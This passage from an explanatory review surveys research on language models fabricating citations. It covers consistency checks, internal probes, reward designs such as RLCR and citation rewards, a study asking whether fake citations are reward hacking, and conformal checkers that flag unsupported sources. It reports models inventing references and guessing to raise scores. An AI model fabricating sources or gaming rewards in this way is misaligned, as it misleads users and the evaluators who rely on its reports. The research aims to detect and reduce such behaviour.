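The closest later test is by Naser, who repeated the whole request for references and found that those a model produced more than once were far more likely to be real. He also compared models with one another, and found that 16.5% of titles matched a real work when one model produced them, 87.4% when two did, and 95.6% when three or more did. Agreement between related models is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%. Naser did not ask the models about authors, so his results don't show how well Agrawal and colleagues' question would work on newer models.

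Consistency across repeated answers may be a better sign that a source is real than that a claim is true. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish a statement that has a basis in the training text from one that is correct. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains has a basis in the text, so a model can repeat it reliably. An invented title usually has no such basis, so its details are likely to vary between attempts.

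The results for trivia fit this explanation. When Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times, agreement with the original answer predicted correctness less well (AUROC 0.765) than stated confidence did (0.790). All three new answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on having Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answer each trivia question ten times. The score is the number of correct answers out of ten, so computing it requires an answer key. Users without one could count only how many answers agreed, and they would miss any error that the model repeats.

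### Signals inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They give it many labeled examples, then test whether it can label new ones from those numbers alone.

Token entropy, another internal signal, needs no training and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mason and Anand found that entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. They report that the signal reversed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. They explain that a model can continue a familiar citation format fluently, while real bibliographic details are harder to predict. They give no figure for the reversal, and two of their captions are inconsistent about whether fabrications in general have higher or lower entropy. For citations, they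 recommend looking up the reference instead of relying on entropy.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Some of their prompts encouraged the model to give references, and others were about landmark court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each item and labelled it supported or not. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, reached 0.71.

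The better probe caught about 72% of the invented items when it was set to flag 10% of the real ones. If 20 of 100 citations were invented, a probe with these rates would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 8 real ones. The study gives no separate score for citations. Its labels also contain errors; in a test with planted mistakes, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

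Obeso and colleagues also warn that many factual errors assert a false relation between real things, and that their probes do not target these errors. Crediting a finding to the wrong paper is one such error. The paper is real and the finding may be too, so there is no invented name or title for the probes to detect.

Even within a single reference, errors in different fields seem to have separate signals in the model. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models produce 108,000 computer science references and checked each field against a database and the web. They trained one probe per field on Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the most accurate references. Each probe detected errors in its own field with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, but scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields, which is close to chance. Since a probe for wrong titles is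 almost no help in detecting wrong authors, it would be rash to assume that a probe for false claims would detect bad sources.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether parts of the model cause the errors. They found 224 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity was associated with wrong titles. Switching these off raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Amplifying the 224 neurons fourfold reduced the share to 4.7%. Across all five fields, however, the advantage of switching off these neurons rather than random ones narrowly missed statistical significance.

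These probes may partly detect features of the text. They measure the model's activity on the words of a finished reference, so they can't show that the model had detected an error before writing it. Naser's classifier, which uses only the text of a reference, did about as well, though on different references. The probe for wrong years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, which would make sense if some years can be recognized as suspicious with little processing.

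### Unreported information or missing information

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model "can be said to 'know' when it is hallucinating references". If they are right, better questions or training could get the model to indicate which references are made up. If the model lacks that information, it has to search for it.

The best evidence that models have information they don't report concerns whether their answers are correct. In Cacioli's trivia test, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same model reached 0.837. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether an answer was correct and another to predict the confidence the model would state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026)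 used two such probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare the direction in a model's internal activity that correlates with accuracy and the direction that correlates with stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

The small cosine shows that the two probes are not identical, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their cosine is also small. Probes that use different directions can still make similar predictions, because different parts of a model's activity often rise and fall together.

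Miao and Ungar found a stronger contrast when they changed the prompt. They calculated the difference between the model's average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then compared it with the corresponding difference for accuracy. The similarity was +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, but −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. This would favour asking about a reference in a separate session, as Agrawal and colleagues did. But DeepSeek Flash gave its trivia answers and confidence together and still reached an AUROC of 0.956, so the problem may not affect stronger models.

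A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model already has an estimate of its own reliability. The researchers train the probe on thousands of labels, and it may learn from them that unfamiliar names are often invented. In that case, the model represents only that a name is unfamiliar, and the probe adds the inference that it may be invented. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected inventions in another model's text almost as well as in its own, with AUROC typically falling by 0.02 to 0.04. The probe must therefore be detecting mainly whether the model reading the text recognises a name, rather than a record of having invented it.

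Training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct. When Cacioli trained Gemma on 2,000 questions labelled with how often it answered them correctly, the AUROC of its stated confidence on new questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774, though its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Training on random labels produced no improvement. The model may have learned to report a signal it already had, or to recognise from the labels which kinds of question it gets wrong.

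The case that models have unreported information about whether a source exists is fairly good. They often have a usable but imperfect sign of whether a title is familiar, and their stated confidence can fail to reflect it. The case is much weaker for whether a source supports a claim, because the model needs to have linked that claim to that document. Huang and colleagues' passively trained model had learned most of the titles but could rarely get from a fact to the document that contained it, and a model's confidence can't reflect a link it never learned.

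None of these studies trained separate probes for the truth of a claim and the validity of its source on the same answers. Doing so would require claims labeled for both, including true claims with bad sources and false claims with good ones. Fadeeva and colleagues' dataset comes close, but its second label covers all the retrieved passages together, not the one the model cites.

Researchers running this test would have to account for the correlation between truth and sourcing. In the earlier example of 100 claims, 65% of the true claims had a valid source, compared with 33% of the false ones, so a probe that perfectly detected valid sources and responded to nothing else would still predict truth with an AUROC of 0.66. To show that a model represents truth and source validity separately, a source probe would have to distinguish valid from invalid sources among true claims, and a truth probe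 would have to distinguish true from false claims among those with invalid sources.

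## What training rewards do to claims and citations

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If doubtful citations raise the average reward, the model will learn to write them.

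### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a student should always guess. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so a model that guesses when unsure beats one that knows just as much but admits it is unsure.

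Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score the response as follows:

- a right answer earns 1
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t)
- "I don't know" earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty for a wrong answer 1, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. The penalty is still needed when the model has a search tool, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

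*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, adds a test of four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the models would have scored worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the same technique improved the score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The test involved no training and shows only which behaviour each scoring rule favours.

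*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model on this reward. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model had behaved the same way at every threshold. The paper attributes this to a routine training step that compares several answers to one question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's spread. If four of eight answers are right and four are wrong, the right ones end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. To fix this, the team removed the division. They also scaled rewards down at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training.

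As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below the required 90%. The reward depended only on the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the same rule would affect citations.

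### A sourced answer under three grading rules

The following is a derivation from Kalai and colleagues' rule, not an experiment, and the probabilities are invented. Suppose a model could state a claim with a 0.9 probability of being true and cite a source with a 0.3 probability of being valid. The probability that both are right is 0.28. With t at 0.5, being wrong costs one point, and the three rules give these expected scores:

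| What the grader scores | Claim with source | Claim alone | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and source as one unit | −0.44 | −1 | 0 |
| The claim only | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| The claim and the source separately | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |

If the grader accepts an answer only when both the claim and its source are right, the sourced answer scores 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44. The claim alone fails because it has no source. The model therefore does best by saying nothing, even though it is 90% sure of the claim.

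If the grader scores only the claim, the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 with or without the citation, so there is no penalty for inventing one. If the grader also scores answers that look well sourced even slightly higher, inventing a citation increases the reward.

Separate grading gives +0.8 for the claim and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for the citation, so the best response is to state the claim and leave out the source. Calculating the expected total doesn't require the joint probability of 0.28, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Separate grading also lets an evaluator set different thresholds for the two parts. A court might tolerate an uncertain legal argument but set t at 0.9 for citations. This citation would then score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.

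This result depends on checking the source accurately. Suppose training uses the lenient judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of citations that support their claims and 30% of those that don't. It would accept this citation 48% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), so the expected score would be −0.04 instead of −0.4. A slightly more lenient judge would make the citation worth including.

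### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. A fake citation is reward hacking if raters reward answers that look sourced without checking the sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea in four experiments and registered the hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data.

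The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, in three equal groups:

- Known-real questions concern well-known works that a capable model should be able to cite.
- Obscure-but-real questions concern works that exist but have few citations, mostly between 2 and 49, so a model is unlikely to remember them.
- Unanswerable questions concern things for which no source exists.

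A model can't recall a suitable source for questions in either of the last two groups. Naboulsi reasoned that if this inability alone explained fake citations, the model should behave similarly in both groups. If training had rewarded fakes, its behaviour should differ between them, and fake citations should rise most steeply during post-training for obscure-but-real questions, where the incentive to fake is strongest.

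Twelve open models answered every question. They came from three families (Tülu 3 in two sizes, and OLMo 2), with one model from each of four training stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final release. A program checked the citations against databases, and an AI judge with web search rechecked those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fake citation.

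On obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases after post-training. The predicted difference between question groups did not appear. The odds of fabrication rose only 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure-but-real questions as for known-real ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). They rose more slowly for unanswerable questions (ratio 0.70), perhaps because fabrication was already common there and had less room to grow.

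With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect size it had registered. Adding three models raised this to 83%, and the ratio for obscure-but-real questions fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly opposite to the prediction. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence that post-training does not especially encourage fake citations where sources are hard to recall.

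The timing also counts against a simple reward explanation. Supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains a model to copy examples and involves no reward, raised the odds of fabrication to about 10 times the base model's. After each of the two later stages, the odds were about 17 times the base model's. Most of the increase therefore came before a reward could have acted directly. A reward could still have had an indirect effect if the examples came from models that had already been trained with one.

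The clearest result came from requesting at least two academic citations in the prompt, with nothing else changed. This raised fabrication in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7% but lowered it in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Requesting a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate of about 45% in post-trained models, so length explains only part of the rise.

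The low rates for base models reflect how rarely they cited anything, rather than care. Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 76.3% for its final release. The Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of those added later, cited heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was prompted for citations. Including that model, the difference between base and post-trained models was 41.5 points.

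An answer with more citations also has more chances to contain a fake one. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the ratio behind the 41.5-point difference from 6.75 to 2.28. But asking for citations increased their number, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the experiment measured.

A fourth prompt told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Under it, 31.9% of answers across all twelve models contained a citation, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt. A sentence in the prompt can make models cite much less without retraining.

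Naboulsi also trained a probe on the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model as it read true and false statements. The probe separated new true statements from false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored 0.434 on real and fake citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from new questions. In this model, the signal for false statements therefore did not help find fake sources, though the first probe may have failed because citations look different from statements on the page.

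The last experiment simulated a careless rater with a simple preference model. The model used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the journals or courts looked. It had no information about whether any source existed. After training on Tülu answers, it compared pairs of answers from the base and final OLMo models and preferred the final model's answer in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. Among pairs with the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6%. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and the realistic details added almost nothing.

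This shows that a plausible reward would favour a model that fabricates more, but nobody used this preference model to train Tülu or OLMo. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". The results could also be explained by post-trained models being better at following instructions, since a model that tries to supply sources it doesn't know will invent some. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

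The percentages are rough. The AI judge was right about 80% of the time when it called a citation fake, it became stricter partway through the study, and Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to validate it. The main figures also include a correction for fakes that the database check had accepted as real. Without this correction, asking for citations produced a difference of 33.5 points instead of 47.8. The judge never labelled a citation as real but unsupportive, so the study measures whether sources exist, not whether they support the claims.

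### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also encourage a model to give its best answer along with an honest estimate of the chance that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for correctness:

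reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximises this by choosing the answer with the highest p and setting q equal to p, so reporting its confidence honestly doesn't require it to give a less accurate answer.

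Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly reported 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, which is higher.

Training on RLCR is like training on all of Kalai and colleagues' thresholds at once. If we multiply their scores at each threshold t by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t then has an average score over all thresholds of qy − q²/2, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This average is half the RLCR reward.

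Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
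| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions the error was still 0.21, less than half the error after training on correctness alone, which had made calibration worse than in the base model.

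Others have had mixed results with the method. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a similar reward failed to change a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper describes these runs as only lightly tuned.

The confidence score in RLCR concerns only the answer. In the HotpotQA experiment, each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. If the model remembered the right answer without a supporting paragraph, the reward still favoured high confidence. If the model from the derivation added its doubtful citation to an answer, its best confidence would still be 90% and its expected reward still 0.81. A well-trained RLCR model could therefore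 accurately report 90% confidence in an answer while citing a reference that is probably worthless.

### Rewarding good citations

A separate line of work rewards citations directly, mostly in agents that search before they write. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses this citation reward for research reports:

citation reward = 0.6 × average support score + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

A citation resolves if its label matches something in the agent's search results. A judge scores support by checking each claim against the text it cites. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights a support score and a structural score equally. Its judge can rate a claim as fully supported if the source backs most of the information in it, and as partly supported even if the source contradicts a small portion. Training on this rating scale may do little to discourage the slightly overstated claims described earlier.

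*DR Tulu* assigns a support score of zero to a claim that needs a citation but has none, the same score as a claim whose citation doesn't support it. An agent that isn't sure which of its search results supports a claim therefore loses nothing by citing one that might, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues found in exams. Measuring the share of citations that resolve doesn't prevent this, because the cited result is real. The agent can also raise its average support score by deleting a true claim it can't source. These are predictions from the formula, and testing them would require comparing the citations of agents trained with and without a penalty for bad guesses.

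*ATTRICITE* (2026) creates a purer version of the same incentive. It trains a small model to find the paper that the author of a passage cited, with a reward of 1 for the right paper and 0 for anything else. Since giving no answer earns the same as a wrong one, the model does best by always naming a paper, however unsure it is.

*FineRef* (2026) uses a rule similar to the bundled rule in the derivation. One part of its reward is +1 if the answer and the citations both pass a quality threshold, and −1 otherwise. An answer with a 0.28 chance of passing on both would score −0.44 on average, as before. But this rule doesn't offer a score of zero for abstaining, so it gives the model no reason to abstain. It also penalises a good answer with a bad citation as heavily as an answer that fails on both.

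Other rewards keep the parts separate. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to cite regions of page images, and its reward adds a term for answer accuracy to terms for how well the cited region matches the right one. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), report quality makes up 70% of the reward and citations 15%. Of those 15 points, 6 depend on whether the cited source exists and 9 on whether it supports the claim, so an agent could accept some bad citations for a small gain in quality. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) guards against the preference for quantity that Naboulsi found by penalising outputs with more than 3.5 citations per source.

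Case studies in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) provide some of the evidence that such rewards change behaviour. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for the final result tended to guess the identities of people and things mentioned early in a question. An agent trained with a citation-aware reward kept searching until it had confirmed every condition, then cited support for each statement. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate a difference but don't measure its size.

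None of these citation rewards includes a term for confidence. An agent trained on one may cite better sources and still be unable to tell the reader which citations are doubtful.

### Two confidence scores for one answer

A model can be trained to give two confidence scores. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents to state an evidence confidence after the last search and an answer confidence after writing the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over eight sets of questions, the answer confidence had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.518 and 0.552 when the model was trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same. On the same test, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.682.

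*DualStake*'s reward compares both numbers with the correctness of the answer, so evidence confidence is not source confidence, despite its name. If an agent repeated the ranking from Germain's hot dog page, it should have high source confidence, but the reward would favour low evidence confidence because the answer would be false.

The two scores also depend on each other, so adding a second score doesn't guarantee a second, independent judgment. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the evidence score with the average from correct answers, the answer score rose. The same change at the end of the answer had much less effect.

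Another limitation of the reward is that it changes linearly with confidence, between 10% and 90%. A model maximises it by reporting 90% whenever its answer's expected score is above half marks and 10% otherwise, so, unlike the Brier penalty, the reward gives the model no reason to report an intermediate confidence such as 60%.

*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A small one finds a path through a database of linked facts and gives it a confidence, and a larger one uses both to answer. In one example, the models must name Snoopy's brother. The path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, only one of whom is right, so its target confidence is 0.5. Adding "male" leaves only Spike and raises the target to 0.75. Both paths accurately reflect the database, but the confidence measures how likely each path is to produce the right answer,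 so it too is a form of truth confidence.

Other work trains or scores confidence at different moments. *CALIBER* (2026) uses one confidence score before reasoning and another after, while *RL-ARC* (2026) uses separate scores for the reasoning and the prediction. *CalibraRL* (2026) works with retrieved documents but still aligns confidence with the correctness of the answer.

| Method | Reward for the answer | Reward for the citation | Reward for confidence |
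|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Correctness | None | One score, for the answer |
| *DualStake* | Correctness | None | Two scores, both for the answer |
| *MCite-RL* | Correctness | Match with the right region | None |
| *Dr.Credit* | Report quality | Existence and support | None |
| *FineRef* | Only jointly with the citation | Only jointly with the answer | None |

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model to give separate confidences for the truth of a claim and the validity of its source, then scored each confidence against its own outcome on the same answers. The reward would be easy to write, with one RLCR term for the claim and another for the citation. With the probabilities from the derivation, the claim term would have an expected value of 0.81 and the citation term 0.09.

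Because 0.09 is above zero, this reward would train the model to keep the doubtful citation and label it 30%, whereas the threshold rule would train it to leave the citation out. Developers would have to decide which behaviour they want. They would also need a separate label for the source of every training answer. *DualStake* suggests checking whether the second score does more than repeat the first.

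## Stating the two uncertainties in an answer

A model that has one confidence for a claim and another for its source still has to put both into words. If each can be high or low, there are four honest answers:

| Truth confidence | Source confidence | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889, according to the 'History' page of its official website." |
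| High | Low | "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889. I am confident of this but cannot name a reliable source." |
| Low | High | "An article on Thomas Germain's website ranks him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. I doubt that the ranking is real." |
| Low | Low | "The town's first railway station may have opened in 1874, but I'm not sure, and I can't name a source." |

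A model that admits there is no source spares the reader a useless search. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, points out that a fabricated citation leaves the reader at a dead end even when the claim is correct. The model could also name the doubtful reference and label it: "This may be in the tower's own history page, but I haven't checked that the page exists." The label helps readers who will check the reference, but not those who copy it without the warning.

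When the source is solid and the claim is doubtful, the model should report what the source says without endorsing it. The verb "ranks" does this in the hot dog example.

A general hedge such as "I'm not certain of this" doesn't show whether the claim or its source is in doubt. After a sentence that gives a date and cites a page for it, the hedge could refer to the date, the page or both, so the writer has to say what is in doubt.

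### What "a 2019 study found" asserts

Models often mention a source without identifying it. "A 2019 study found that the drug lowers blood pressure" sounds more careful than "the drug lowers blood pressure", but it makes more claims: that a study exists, that it dates from 2019, and that it reports this result. "Found", unlike "reported", also implies that the result is true.

Suppose a model has good grounds for 85% confidence that the drug works and 80% confidence that some study has reported this. If a study did report it, the model gives a 50% chance that one from 2019 did. These invented numbers give each wording a different probability of being right:

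| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | 85% |
| At least one study has reported that the drug lowers blood pressure. | 80% |
| A 2019 study reported that the drug lowers blood pressure. | 40% |
| A 2019 study found that the drug lowers blood pressure. | At most 40% |

Including the year halves the probability and hardly helps the reader, who still has no title or author to look up. The automatic checks described earlier can't test the sentence either, because they need a title, an identifier or a link. Someone who searches and finds no such study can't be sure they searched for the right thing. A model with these confidences should write "the drug probably lowers blood pressure, but I can't identify a study that shows it".

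### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" (OpenAI, 2025). In a separate rule on objectivity, it asked for evidence-based information from reliable sources, with citations "when appropriate". Neither rule specifies how sure a model should be of a source before citing it, or whether the confidence it reports should cover the claim, the source or both.

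The rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model would probably break this rule if it had reason to doubt a reference and didn't say so. It would not break the rule if it had no sign that the reference was wrong. Users can override the rule only by asking explicitly, for example by requesting made-up government statistics for a satirical article, so a prompt that demands five references does not permit the model to invent any.

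OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a version of the Spec organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That description fits both uncertainty about a claim and uncertainty about its source. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

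In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

### Prompts that demand citations

Users and companies can make it harder to answer honestly by insisting on a source for everything. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Stricter citation requirements came with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Without requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. Requiring citations seems to have shifted errors from the claims to the references, but the sample was small, averaging nine documents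 per system.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested four older models on 144 questions from six areas of study. The models had no search tool, and every prompt requested a fixed number of references. The researchers compared five prompts:

- The baseline requested a paragraph with five references.
- The date limit added a range of publication years, typically five years ending in 2025.
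- The survey prompt requested eight references, grouped by approach.
- The non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as some commercial writing assistants do.
- The last prompt combined all three constraints.

A program compared the 17,443 references with two databases and confirmed these shares:

| Model | Baseline | Date limit | Survey | Non-disclosure | All three |
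|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The date limit did the most damage of any single constraint, even though fewer than 3% of the references fell outside the requested years. A company that checked only whether its model followed the instructions would have missed the damage.

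Requesting more references did not always lower the confirmed share. Claude Sonnet's rose by 9.4 percentage points under the survey prompt, possibly because a broad survey let it draw on well-known papers.

Non-disclosure had a subtler effect. Models left out more DOIs, which made their references harder to confirm or reject.

The true shares are uncertain because the program could not classify 36% to 61% of the references, depending on the model and prompt. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. If the same split holds for all the unclassified references, Claude Sonnet's best result would rise from 47.5% to about 52%, and the fabricated share would range from 33% to 75%.

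The models kept supplying references even when almost none were real. With all three constraints, GPT-4o gave an average of 7.4 of the eight references requested, and the program could confirm about one in 200 of them. None of the five prompts invited the model to give fewer references or to mark a claim as unsourced. Naboulsi's results with a prompt that favoured admitting uncertainty suggest that inviting the model to do so would help.

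### Checking after the answer is written

Another approach is to let the model write its answer and have separate software check the citations. The link checker described earlier tests only whether a page exists. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, built a "guard" that checks support in answers from research agents:

1. A small language model scores how likely the cited passage is to support the sentence.
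2. If the score is too low, a keyword search ranks the other passages that the agent received.
3. The small model scores the top-ranked passage. If that passage supports the sentence, the guard moves the citation to it and leaves the sentence unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the guard marks the citation as unverified and leaves it for a person to review.

In one case, an agent wrote about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information but cited a passage that mentioned only training on potentially sensitive data. The guard changed the citation to a passage about how machine learning models leak information.

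The second scoring step is necessary because a passage that contradicts a sentence often uses the same words. On a test set with known answers, the keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But in the agents' real answers, most of the flagged claims had no support in any passage, so the guard could only flag them.

#### The promised catch rate

The guard flags every citation with a score at or below a threshold, which an operator sets using a method called conformal prediction. The operator starts with n citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score in this list, where

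k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and 1 − α is the share of unsupported citations that the operator wants to catch. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, (26 × 0.9) is 23.4, so the threshold is the 24th score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 24 in 26 chance, or 92%, of scoring at or below the threshold. Goo and colleagues measured the same 92% with 25 labels, compared with 85% for a simpler method that skips the correction for small samples.

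The guarantee is an average over possible samples of labelled citations, so one unlucky sample can fall short. It also requires new unsupported citations to resemble the labelled ones. The researchers first set the threshold using easy examples, which paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. With that threshold, the guard caught only 37% of harder cases, in which people had judged that a passage on the right topic didn't support the claim. The target was 90%. Setting a new threshold with harder examples restored the guarantee but left more citations to review.

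This also affects the paper's estimate of how much review is needed. At a 90% target, the guard flagged about 3% of citations from one research agent and 6% from another. Those figures come from the threshold set on easy examples, so an operator who wants to catch 90% of subtle errors should expect to review more citations.

An operator can convert a guard's catch rate into a source confidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 citations are unsupported, and that the guard flags 18 of these along with 10 good ones. Of the 72 citations it leaves unflagged, 70 are good, so an unflagged citation has a source confidence of 97%. A flagged one has 36%. If the guard caught only 37% of the unsupported citations, the figure for unflagged ones would fall to about 85%. The calculation requires an estimate of how many citations are unsupported, and the estimate depends on the checker. When Goo and colleagues ran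 five checkers on the same answers, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%.

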